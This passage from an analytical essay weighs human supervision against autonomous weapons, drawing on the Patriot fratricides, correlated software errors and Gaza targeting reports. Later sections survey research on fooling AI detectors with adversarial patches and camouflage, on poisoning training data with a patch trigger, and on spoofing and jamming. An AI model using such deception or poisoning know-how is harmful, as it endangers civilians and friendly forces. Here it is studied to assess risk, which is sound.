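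Both accounts may therefore be true of different units or weeks. Elliott similarly concludes that the military described how the process should work, while the sources described how people used it under pressure. He adds that Israel reported striking 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and guesses that about ten lawyers were on duty at a time. Each lawyer would then have had about 17 minutes per target, which he considers too little for a diligent review. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied below the article that not every target needs a lawyer's review and that Elliott relied too readily on unnamed sources. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot settle the facts without access to the military's systems.

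The reported cut from two human sources to one may have mattered more than the number of seconds. In an invented example, 10% of the names are wrong, and each human source mistakenly confirms a fifth of the wrong names. Requiring one source would leave 2% of the original names wrongly confirmed, while requiring two independent sources would leave 0.4%. The second source helps much less if both have heard the same rumour.

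The Post also reported that senior commanders could not tell whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. A commander might therefore mistake two reports based on the same software for independent confirmation. The US military seems to have had a related problem during the war with Iran. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a CNN report that American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had misidentified its cargo. People were involved throughout, and one of them caught the mistake after aircraft were already in the air, but several others had presumably trusted the report without knowing where its central claim came from.

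### Can human and machine errors still be separated?

In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a reply to Heller's case for autonomous weapons, the international lawyer Bo (2025) objects to asking whether people or machines make fewer mistakes. She argues that people and machines already work as parts of one system, so their errors are linked. Programmers choose what counts as suspicious, other people label the training data, and the software's output influences what analysts believe. If an analyst approves a strike on a civilian because the software treats frequent changes of phone number as a sign of militancy, the programmers, data labelers, software and analyst have all contributed to the mistake.

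Some human errors are "forced", a term Bo takes from the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik. A person makes the final mistake, but earlier choices made it inevitable. For example, an analyst's mistake may be forced if they had 20 seconds to decide and no access to the underlying intelligence. Investigators who recorded only "operator error" would miss the cause, which would remain if the army replaced the operator with a machine.

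Bo also asks how anyone can compare the machine's error rate with a human one when there are no statistics on human error. She argues that legal targeting requires judgments about context that an accuracy score for recognising objects does not measure.

Her objections rule out the common shortcut of measuring the machine in one test and the person in another, then multiplying their error rates. They also mean an army has to measure v again whenever it updates its software, because the new version makes different mistakes and users may trust it more.

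Even when errors are linked, counting the wrongful strikes and harmful misses that each complete arrangement produces under the same conditions is enough to compare expected harm. The comparison does not require dividing the blame, though that division matters a great deal for Bo's main concern, which is who should answer for a war crime.

She argues that rushed decision support has even greater potential for error than autonomous weapons, because of its speed and scale. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, similarly argues that such software could affect far more lives. Neither gives figures, and an autonomous weapon could be at least as fast. If a supervisor approves everything, supervised targeting should produce the same strikes as the machine would alone.

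A supervised weapon can cause more wrongful strikes than an autonomous one if engineers expect a person to catch false alarms and so let the machine raise more of them. In the earlier illustrative case with 5% lawful targets, a weapon working alone at its best threshold produces about 5 wrongful strikes. The best threshold for the same weapon with a supervisor is looser, and produces about 4 if the supervisor rejects 60% of the false alarms. If the supervisor instead relies on the machine and approves everything, the looser threshold produces about 10, twice as many as the weapon working alone at its own best threshold.

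### What makes a check better

Independent information probably helps a reviewer most. A reviewer who sees only the machine's image and label is unlikely to notice the machine's mistakes, but a second sensor, a recent report from someone on the ground or a map of hospitals can reveal them. The information also has to be current. After the strike on a school in Minab, which Keating says probably resulted from outdated data, Palantir changed its Maven system to re-examine the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. That may catch old data, but the check is still part of the same system, so a person should also be able to see the date and origin of each piece of evidence.

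To keep people's judgment independent, Holbrook and colleagues suggest making them think before they receive the machine's advice, or giving the advice only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. They are not sufficient, because participants in the drone experiments also answered first and then mostly deferred to the machine. Having a second person judge the target without ever seeing the machine's answer would be safer, though it takes more staff.

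Dividing the task between a person and software may work better than having both do all of it. In the 2026 meta-analysis, teams in which people and AI handled different parts tended to do better, although this finding was exploratory and could reflect other features of those experiments. In targeting, software might find the vehicles and a person judge whether their behaviour or surroundings suggest civilians. The person would then be making a separate judgment instead of reviewing the machine's. Explaining the machine's advice to the person is less promising. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. The 2026 one associated them with better results than people achieved alone, but a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could make results worse.

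Training is worth trying, especially practice with the system's actual mistakes. The cadets' results suggest that training may help people resist wrong advice, but offer no evidence that it helps them accept correct advice. An army that teaches its operators only to be suspicious could raise w along with v.

How long a supervisor can spend on each decision depends on how many decisions they have to make. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed Israel's target centre early in the war. If all 300 had done nothing but vet a list of 37,000 names for eight hours a day, they would have finished in about 40 minutes at 20 seconds per name, most of a working day at three minutes per name, or 77 days at five hours per name. A commander who wants thorough checks therefore has to hire many more analysts, accept far fewer targets, or decide which targets get the five hours.

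Armies could also test their supervisors by secretly mixing known false alarms into the stream of proposed targets, with a safeguard to prevent any real attack on them. The share of false alarms that supervisors rejected would be a direct estimate of v, and adding known lawful targets would give an estimate of w. Such tests might also keep supervisors alert, since regularly encountering false alarms would give them a reason to look for more.

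## Faults shared by every copy of a weapon

Two armies can average the same number of wrongful strikes and still run very different risks. Suppose the first has 1,000 crews, each with a 1% chance per year of carrying out one wrongful strike, independently of the others. The second has 1,000 autonomous weapons running the same program. Each year there is a 1% chance that a defect in the program makes every weapon carry out one wrongful strike, and otherwise they carry out none. Both armies average 10 wrongful strikes a year.

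The crews make between 4 and 16 wrongful strikes in about 96% of years. The weapons make none in 99 years out of 100, and 1,000 in the other. The standard deviation, which measures how far the yearly totals typically lie from the average, is about 3 for the crews and about 100 for the weapons. For n units that each err with probability p, it is

$$\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)\,[\,1+(n-1)\,\rho\,]}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two units, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Even a small correlation matters when there are many units. At ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation is already about 10.

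If every wrongful strike does the same harm, the two armies have the same expected harm. The shared defect is worse only if a thousand wrongful strikes at once do more than a thousand times the harm of one. They plausibly would, since hospitals could not treat so many wounded, and an army that shot down much of its own air force might lose the war. If harm rose with the square of the number of strikes in a year, for example, the expected harm of the weapons would be about 91 times that of the crews.

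A shared defect is also hard to predict, because using 1,000 copies for a year does not provide 1,000 independent trials of it. Over ten years, the crews would make about 100 wrongful strikes, while the weapons would have a 90% chance of a perfect record. Anyone who compared the two records would probably choose the weapons.

Shared defects can also cause misses. During the 1991 Gulf War, a software problem in a Patriot battery's control computer let an Iraqi missile through, killing 28 Americans in a barracks, according to a government report quoted by The Register (2004).

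### How much people's mistakes overlap

Real crews are not fully independent, and copies of a program do not always fail together. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured the overlap between mistakes with a score called error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

Two observers agree on an image if both identify it correctly or both get it wrong. A score of 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

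The experiments used altered pictures, such as silhouettes and line drawings, which people saw for a fifth of a second. In all three experiments, the mistakes of sixteen image-recognition networks of various designs overlapped more than people's mistakes did. But people's mistakes also overlapped well beyond chance. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), the average overlap score between pairs of people on a panel of ten was 0.489, with pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. At that average, two people who each misjudge 28% of images would both be wrong on about 18%, compared with 8% if their mistakes were independent.

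The errors of people and networks overlapped much less. Geirhos and colleagues found almost no overlap beyond chance in two of the experiments, and *LAION-C* (2025) reports overlap scores of 0.15 to 0.45 for newer models. This is encouraging for supervision, at least if the supervisor judges the image before seeing the machine's answer.

People also disagree with one another more than networks do. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026), people gave more than one valid label to 50.4% of the images in a standard test set, while the models gave one. When a scene is ambiguous, some crews will therefore fire and others won't, although this disagreement does not make people more accurate.

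In all these tests, everyone saw the same pictures. In a war, each crew and each copy of a weapon sees a different scene, so a shared weakness causes many mistakes at once only if something triggers it in many places. The trigger can be trivial. According to CNAS, eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line. An enemy may also look for such a trigger.

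### What a weapon can do before someone stops it

The F-22 story comes from Paul Scharre's 2016 report for CNAS. Scharre argues that the risk of an autonomous weapon depends on how often it fails and how much damage it can do before a person stops it. This "damage potential" grows with warhead size, speed of attack, ammunition on board, range and the time a person needs to step in. Because a flaw in one weapon is probably present in other copies, Scharre says armies must add up the damage potential of all the weapons of that type in use at once.

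He compares four weapons that attack radars, all with the same faulty seeker. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar, so it has little chance to find a wrong target. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search for more than two and a half hours but has only one warhead. The other two are versions of a hypothetical drone that carries several missiles and might patrol for 8 to 24 hours. In one version, a person approves each target and can stop approving after the first mistake. In the other, nobody approves targets, so the drone can go on attacking wrong ones until it runs out of missiles.

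A simple formula expresses the argument:

$$\text{wrongful strikes before the halt} = A \times e \times q \times t$$

A is the number of active weapons, e is the number of engagements per weapon per hour, q is the share of engagements that the defect makes wrong, and t is the number of hours until someone halts the weapons. The ammunition on board sets an upper limit.

Suppose 100 weapons each attack one target an hour, and a defect makes half of the attacks wrong. These numbers are invented.

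| When the weapons stop | Expected wrongful strikes |
|---|---|
| After six hours | 300 |
| After six hours, with only two missiles each | 100 |
| After one engagement each | 50 |
| All of them, after the first engagement by any | 0.5 |

The last row is hard to achieve. With 100 weapons, an engagement occurs every 36 seconds on average, so someone would have to recognise the mistake and recall every weapon in about that time. Making each weapon wait for a person after each attack is easier, but all 100 can still make the same first mistake.

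A supervisor can lower q by rejecting a share v of the false alarms, and can shorten t by noticing that something has gone wrong. Even a supervisor who approved the first false alarm can refuse the next one after seeing a burning bus. Scharre's case for keeping a person as a "fail-safe" rests mainly on shortening t, so it is weaker where supervisors do not find out what they hit.

People can also be slow to stop firing. In December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two friendly fighter jets over the Red Sea within about a minute, hitting the first and narrowly missing the second, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the officer on watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after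 the first report of an engagement. The ship fired no more missiles at friendly jets, but a weapon that kept firing at the same rate would have fired about ten more in that time.

### The Patriots in 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, and these incidents are the best-documented test of Scharre's argument. The first aircraft was a British Tornado, descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2004) summarises the official inquiry.

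The Patriot computer recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight path and partly by their failure to answer an identification signal. Its flight-path criteria covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and the descending Tornado met them. The jet also did not answer the signal, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. A second, unencrypted code might have identified the jet, but the Patriot battery had not loaded those codes.

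The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence, as their rules allowed. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on identifying false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

American officials blamed the misidentification on the jet's transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributing factors, including the classification criteria and the crew's training. Faulty criteria or training shared by every battery endanger any aircraft that flies past a battery, whereas a broken transponder endangers only the aircraft carrying it.

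The missing identification signal helped to cause the wrong classification, and the crew trusted that classification. As safeguards, the classifier, the signal and the operator were therefore less independent than Scharre describes, and their joint failure was less of a coincidence.

Other Patriot units had similar problems. A television reporter with one battery saw it display missiles that did not exist and label American aircraft as missiles, according to *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004). AP's *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported that two days after the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it. The strike destroyed the radar but killed nobody.

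Commanders had meanwhile put the launchers on standby as a safeguard, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). John Hawley, an Army psychologist, had warned about the automatic mode in 1992 and later investigated the accidents.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a track that looked like an incoming ballistic missile. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. Its missile switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

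The official summary describes the second accident differently. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile. Each report increased confidence in the others, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. If this version is right, the second battery's report seemed to confirm the first, although both came from the same kind of system.

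After the second accident, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and they launched no more missiles in that war. This weakened the defence against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission to fire. Hawley notes that, luckily, no more ballistic missiles came.

Scharre thinks a Patriot that nobody could halt might have shot down far more friendly aircraft, because the conditions that led to the Tornado shootdown could easily have recurred. That is plausible, but having people approve each shot did not stop the shootdowns. The crew approved the shot at the Tornado, and the extra human step that commanders added afterwards did not prevent the F/A-18 shootdown. Commanders outside the batteries stopped the shootdowns by withdrawing permission to fire, and they could do the same with autonomous weapons they can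 still contact. The case therefore supports keeping a way to switch off every copy more strongly than it supports having a person approve each shot.

### Accidents that nobody can rule out

Scharre sees the shoot-downs as examples of what the sociologist Charles Perrow calls "normal accidents". In Perrow's theory, these happen in systems that are both complex, so their parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can react. Such accidents may be rare, but over a long enough time some will happen.

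Perrow's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture from a leaky seal shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. The emergency cooling system started, but someone had left one of its valves closed, and a repair tag hid the warning light. Then a pressure-release valve stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this happened within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to discover the stuck one. They had the authority to intervene the whole time, but did not know what was wrong.

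On this theory, human approval helps by loosening the coupling. The American C-RAM system shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases. It tracks friendly aircraft and marks areas where it must not fire, but an operator still approves each engagement, so a mistake about one target does not have to lead directly to a second wrong shot.

Any activity with a risk above zero, including sending soldiers to checkpoints, will eventually lead to an accident. Comparing human-supervised and autonomous targeting requires estimates of how often accidents happen, and these can be very wrong for complex systems. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later.

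Some organisations have kept accidents very rare. Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. After losing the Thresher in 1963, it introduced SUBSAFE, a safety programme covering design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003, the Navy had lost only one more submarine, which it had not certified under the programme. At the old rate, it would have lost about 13. Changes in the submarines and the size of the fleet may explain part of the improvement, but such a large drop suggests that careful organisations can make accidents in complex systems much rarer.

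Scharre doubts that every army could take the same care with every autonomous weapon, and points out that Soviet and Russian submarines had far more accidents than American ones. Even in 2017, Hawley did not count the Patriot units as high-reliability organisations. NASA's engineers eliminated the known errors in the shuttle's roughly 500,000 lines of code, but the F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines. Scharre gives a rate of 0.1 to 0.5 errors per thousand lines for rigorously tested software, which would leave 2,000 to 10,000 errors in the F-35's code, though most would presumably be harmless. An army seems unlikely to take as much care with a cheap drone that it builds by the thousand as SUBSAFE takes with submarines.

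### Correcting programs and correcting people

Once engineers find a defect in software, they can correct it in every copy, while each new crew has to learn to avoid the same mistake. Hawley writes that the Army moves Patriot crews to other jobs before they become truly proficient.

The value of this advantage depends on how the army discovers the defect. Suppose engineers in the opening example permanently remove the defect after its first disaster, and no other defect appears. The weapons would then cause an average of 260 wrongful strikes over 30 years, compared with 300 for the crews. The gain is modest because the army learns of the defect only when all 1,000 weapons fail. Testing each new version on ten weapons first would help with defects that show up quickly, but a defect with a 1% chance of appearing in a year would almost certainly not appear in a month's trial.

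Armies also have to act on what they learn. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that tests before the war had shown that the system misclassified aircraft. Software upgrades did not fully solve the problem, and crews were not warned about it in training. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed the identification system, which had performed poorly in many exercises. The Army changed the software and the training after the war, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that tests of new software still produced similar incidents. An update can also introduce a new defect into every copy.

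An army could avoid relying on one program by buying several. If it divided the 1,000 weapons equally among ten programs with independent defects, the average would remain 10 wrongful strikes a year, but the standard deviation would fall from about 100 to about 31. However, it is difficult to get programs whose defects are independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written separately by different people failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. A repetition with 48 programs written by 23 AI models also found many shared failures. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), many future AI agents will probably run on a few similar models, which would make the problem worse.

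People share faults for similar reasons. All the Patriot crews had learned to trust the same software. One wrong intelligence report about a white Corolla can mislead every drone crew over a city, and one bad rule of engagement can affect a whole army. If the errors of the 1,000 crews in the opening example had a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation of their total errors would be about 32, slightly more than that of the weapons with ten independent programs. No one seems to have measured this correlation in combat, so the claim that human errors stay small and scattered is partly an assumption.

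However, people can refuse an order that makes no sense. Scharre imagines soldiers receiving a radio order to attack friendly forces, or target coordinates that match their own base, and expects them to dismiss both as a trick or an error. If a mistaken order goes to 1,000 crews, each can refuse it, and the first to object may warn the rest. This protection is weakest among crews who, like the Patriot operators, have learned not to question what they are told.

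## Deception and jamming by the enemy

Engineers usually measure a weapon's error rate when nobody is trying to make it fail, but in war the enemy will try, and needs only one reliable weakness. Suppose a classifier misjudges one paint scheme in 10,000. A test on randomly chosen vehicles would probably never include that scheme, but an enemy who found it could paint it on every truck. Engineers could then no longer conclude from 3,000 trials without an error that the rate is below about 0.1%, because that rule holds only if the weapon meets the same mix of objects in use as in the trials.

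If the enemy uses deception in a share d of engagements, the overall error rate is

$$e = (1-d)\,e_{\text{normal}} + d\,e_{\text{deceived}}$$

In an invented example, a weapon errs 1% of the time normally and 60% of the time under deception, and the enemy uses deception in 10% of engagements. The overall error rate is 0.9% + 6% = 6.9%. Halving the normal error rate would lower this only to 6.45%. Engineers can measure the normal error rate on a test range and estimate the error rate under tricks they have thought of. They can't measure how often the enemy will use deception, because the enemy decides that, and will presumably use a trick more if it works.

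### Decoys, camouflage, false positions and bad data

The simplest method is the decoy, such as a mock missile launcher that draws fire away from a real one. Soldiers also disguise real equipment with nets, branches or paint. To fool neural networks, researchers have developed adversarial patches, which are printed patterns optimized by computer to lower a detector's confidence or make it produce a wrong label. An enemy with access to the training data may also be able to introduce errors into a classifier before an army fields it.

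Spoofed navigation signals give a weapon a false position without changing its camera image. This undermines a main safeguard of fully autonomous weapons, the rule that they may attack only within a certain area, because a weapon could leave that area while its computer still calculates that it is inside. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) cites a Ukrainian ministry as saying that drones compare roads, rivers and other landmarks with stored satellite images so that they do not have to rely on satellite signals.

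The effect of enemy deception or jamming on expected harm depends mainly on whether it hides a lawful target, which raises the miss rate m, or makes civilians or friendly forces look like a target, which raises the false-alarm rate f. An attack on a decoy wastes a missile but harms nobody unless people are nearby.

### Hiding a vehicle

Ordinary camouflage can be enough to make a detector less accurate. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. Its average precision was 86.6 out of 100 on new photographs without camouflage, but 56.8 on 303 photographs of vehicles under foliage, nets or multi-spectral camouflage.

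The vehicles generally remained easy to see in these close-up pictures, which were taken from the ground. The detector's main problem was telling similar types apart. Such mistakes could still be deadly, because the types included the Russian T-90 tank and the American M1A2, and an army that confused them might fire on its own side. The score does not show which types the detector confused.

Stein and colleagues then used an AI image editor to add camouflage to the training photographs, which raised the score to 69.9. This recovered a little under half of the loss, but they knew in advance which kinds of camouflage to prepare for, and an enemy can switch to another kind.

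*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) tested printed patterns on the roofs of three real cars or on the ground around them. Woo and Lee filmed the cars from about 40 and 60 metres up. The patterns reduced the detector's average confidence that a vehicle was present to between 20% and 75% of its normal level. Whether such a car escapes attack depends on the weapon's confidence threshold.

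Patterns around the car worked better than roof patterns in simulation, but roof patterns generally worked better outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placement and changes in viewpoint make the patterns around the car less effective. Covering part of the roof also explains some of the effect, since a random pattern there reduced the detector's confidence by 29% in simulation, compared with 73% for the computed pattern. The researchers also knew everything about the detector, which an enemy usually would not.

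Battlefield conditions can weaken camouflage patterns designed to confuse a detector. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) found that fog and rain obscured the details these patterns rely on, and that some of those details disappeared with distance.

### Does the same trick work on other software?

An enemy who captures one drone may be able to study its software and prepare for every drone that runs the same software. Without a captured drone, the enemy has to design a deceptive pattern using other software and hope that it also fools the drone's.

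In laboratory tests, camouflage often fools AI models that look for vehicles. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) altered aerial photographs so that cars resembled their surroundings or common objects such as trees. The average precision of detectors that had not been used to design the camouflage fell by 59 to 87 points out of 100. When general-purpose AI models were asked whether a picture contained a vehicle, their accuracy fell from 96% to about 11%. An army that added a second AI model to check the first might therefore gain little protection. However, these results come from edited photographs, and the physical test was limited to projecting camouflage onto 3D-printed models.

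*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a physical test of camouflage designed to fool four detectors, though the test used a model car at one-eighteenth scale. Those four detectors' confidence fell below 50% in about 66% of cases, and other detectors' confidence did so in 71% to 73%. These rates were roughly 10 percentage points lower than in simulation.

Commercial traffic sign recognition systems have proved harder to fool than laboratory ones. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports tests of 30 combinations of published attacks and systems in cars on sale. The attack had no effect in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both of which involved the same car model. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a newer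 attack that succeeded 84% of the time against a laboratory detector other than the one it was designed for, but earlier attacks' high success rates in the laboratory did not predict success against commercial systems.

As with the commercial systems, outsiders probably cannot inspect a weapon's software. However, an enemy army has more money and a stronger motive than a university laboratory, and it may have wreckage to study. None of these experiments measured the deceived error rate of a real weapon.

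### Making something else look like a target

Most of these experiments measured hiding, which causes misses rather than mistaken attacks on civilians. But hiding can still endanger civilians if an army responds by lowering its firing threshold. Suppose camouflage lowers the scores that lawful targets get from the earlier 95%-accurate classifier, which has bell-curve scores, by one standard deviation, while civilian cars look the same as before. The miss rate rises from 5% to 26%. If the army lowers the threshold until the miss rate returns to 5%, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 26%. Among 950 non-targets, there would be about 247 false alarms instead of 47.5.

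Hiding people from a detector can also kill bystanders directly. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a detector recognised a person with over 90% confidence when they held a blank sheet of paper, but failed to detect the same person when they held a printed patch. A weapon that holds fire when it detects people near its target would not hold fire for someone it cannot detect.

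An enemy might deliberately make other objects look like targets to turn weapons against their own side, or to cause civilian deaths that discredit the army using them. The evidence that this is possible is thinner and mostly comes from outside the military:

- *Adversarial Patch* (2017) describes a sticker that made a classifier identify a photographed scene as a toaster with 99% confidence. It also mentions an altered turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle.
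- *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022) sets out to make any car that carries a patch register as a bus, truck or emergency vehicle.
- *SABER* (2025) reports that an object placed beside a car made a detector report two vehicles instead of one.

These experiments show that a false target is possible, but not how often one would work against a weapon.

Tampered training data could also make a detector mistake civilian objects for military ones. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) tested tampering meant to make detectors label anything in a picture with a certain patch, including civilian cars, as a military truck. When 20% of the training images were tampered with, at most 10% of attempts succeeded. With 40%, up to 52% succeeded, but the detector with the 52% success rate also scored lower on clean images, falling from about 94 to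 72, which an army would probably notice in testing.

In many cases, the detectors also mislabelled clean images about as often as images with the patch, so the false labels in the training data may have caused much of the mislabelling without the patch. This makes the method poorly suited to precise sabotage, but a detector that labels ordinary cars as military trucks endangers every driver if an army fields it anyway.

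Liezenga and colleagues also built software to find tampered images. Given one tampered and one clean image of vehicles, it would rate the tampered one as more suspicious about 94% of the time. It detects patches, so it would presumably miss an image with a false label but no patch.

### What people notice

ARI argues that humans must stay involved because they can recognise adversarial attacks that algorithms cannot, but gives no experimental evidence. The claim is plausible for printed patches, which Liezenga and colleagues describe as easy for the human eye to spot. A supervisor looking at a clear picture of a family car with a strange poster on its roof has good reason to doubt the label "military truck". The claim is less plausible for decoys, which armies built to fool people long before weapons used neural networks.

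The benefit of supervision therefore depends on whether a trick that fools the targeting system also fools the supervisor. In the example with an overall error rate of 6.9%, suppose that all the errors are false alarms and that a supervisor rejects 60% of the ordinary ones. If the supervisor also rejects 95% of those caused by deception, the error rate after review is about 0.7%. If the deception fools people almost as well as it fools the system, and the supervisor rejects only 10% of the false alarms it causes, the rate is about 5.8%. Automation bias could push the rate towards the higher figure even when a supervisor is able to see the trick.

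Supervision helps much less against hiding, because a supervisor who reviews only alarms cannot find targets the machine missed. A supervisor who watches the whole video may also miss a hidden tank. Fang and colleagues asked people which camouflage best matched its surroundings, but did not test whether those people could still find the vehicles.

People also fall for false images. Ynetnews' *Not just missiles and jets* reports that the Tehran Times published a satellite picture of an American radar that Iran had supposedly destroyed in the 2026 war. It was a year-old image from Bahrain that someone had altered with Google's Gemini. Analysts exposed it by comparing it with older satellite images. Other pictures from the war appeared to show strikes on decoy aircraft that Iran had painted on the ground. According to Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite”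 Images*, these pictures were also AI-generated, although Iran has used mock missile launchers in past conflicts.

The fakes were aimed at the public. Military analysts may be harder to deceive, but they too would probably need independent evidence to detect a good fake.

*Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) reports a small experiment that compared people and software directly. A team playing the enemy attempted nine feints, or mock manoeuvres. The software identified four and the human staff three. Together they would have found between four and seven, depending on how many feints both identified, so adding people may not have helped. Nine feints are too few to show which is better, and the enemy team hid no forces. There appears to be no published test of whether people and machines resist deception better together than either does alone.

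### When the enemy cuts the link

Jamming blocks the radio signals between a weapon and its operator, and only supervised weapons need those signals. ARI calls the loss of communications the strongest operational reason for autonomy, but it also warns that the risk of unintended attacks is highest when nobody can recall the weapon.

Jamming is a major reason for adding autonomy to drones in Ukraine. Trench Art quotes Jajcay, who served with a drone team there and found ordinary piloted drones "highly susceptible" to jamming. Trench Art reports that the spread of AI guidance for the last part of the flight has since largely solved the problem. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian software for recognising and approaching targets that manufacturers can add to different drones. The Institute for the Study of War's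 *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) lists getting round jamming among the aims of both Russia and Ukraine.

But operators can still supervise some drones despite jamming. Schwennesen reports in *Eyewitness to war* that interference with control links has not disabled Ukraine's small-drone force, although the video signal remains an acute weakness. Both sides also fly some drones on long fibre-optic cables, which radio jammers cannot affect. None of these accounts gives the share of attacks that jamming stops, so the harm caused by losing supervised drones is hard to estimate.

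### Abort, continue or choose

When a supervised weapon loses its link to its operator, it can abort the attack, continue against the target a person approved, or choose a target itself.

If a drone aborts its attack when jamming cuts the operator's link, it avoids a wrongful strike but lets every lawful target escape, and it may still fall on someone. If it continues, it attacks the target the operator chose. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a drone that locked on to its target and flew on after losing the signal. Nobody can then call off the attack if a child walks up to the target. A few seconds without a link may add little risk, but a long flight leaves time for people to arrive. If the drone chooses its own target, the harm depends on its classifier's accuracy and the base rate of lawful targets.

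In an invented example, 100 drones lose their links to the operator, and each one that does not abort hits something. If they continue to the targets the operator chose, eight hit the wrong thing, either because the operator chose badly or because the situation changed. If they choose their own targets, they use the 95%-accurate classifier from the earlier illustrative cases. The example excludes harm to bystanders.

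| After losing the link | Wrongful strikes | Correct strikes | Less harmful than aborting if a missed target is worse than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | 0 | 0 | – |
| Continue against the approved target | 8 | 92 | 0.09 wrongful strikes |
| Choose, where 5% of objects are lawful targets | 50 | 50 | 1 wrongful strike |
| Choose, where 90% are lawful targets | 0.6 | 99.4 | 0.006 wrongful strikes |

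Where most objects are civilian, it is far safer for the machine to continue with a target its operators already chose than to choose one itself. A machine that chooses its own targets may make fewer mistakes than the operators did where nearly everything is a lawful target, unless the enemy has filled the area with decoys or disguised other objects as targets.

Real drones can combine these options. The Ukrainian long-range drones that compare landmarks with satellite images also analyse live video in the final phase to identify military equipment. As in Zaporizhzhia, people may have approved the site but let software choose which object to strike there.

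Jamming weakens the case for supervision even if every jammed weapon aborts. In the earlier case with 5% lawful targets, supervision reduced expected harm as long as a missed target was no more than six times as bad as a wrongful strike. If jamming forces the weapon to abort in 70% of engagements, 88% of false alarms lead to no strike, but so do 73% of true detections. Supervision then reduces expected harm only if a missed target is less than about 1.2 times as bad as a wrongful strike.

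If the weapon instead chooses its own targets whenever it loses the link, the same supervisor stops only 18% of the false alarms, because nobody reviews the 70% of engagements in which the link is lost. The enemy can also choose when a person is involved. An army that had disguised civilian cars as military trucks could jam the link just before an attack, so that the supervisor would have no chance to notice the disguise.

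The case for letting a weapon choose its own target is stronger for interceptor drones. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*, Russia has fitted jammers to some of its long-range attack drones to suppress Ukraine's interceptors. A US analyst described the early results as mixed. If an interceptor aborts when it loses its link, the attack drone may reach a city, and there are usually few civilian objects in the air that an interceptor could mistake for an attack drone. Its software would still have to distinguish Russian drones from Ukrainian ones, and falling debris could kill people below.

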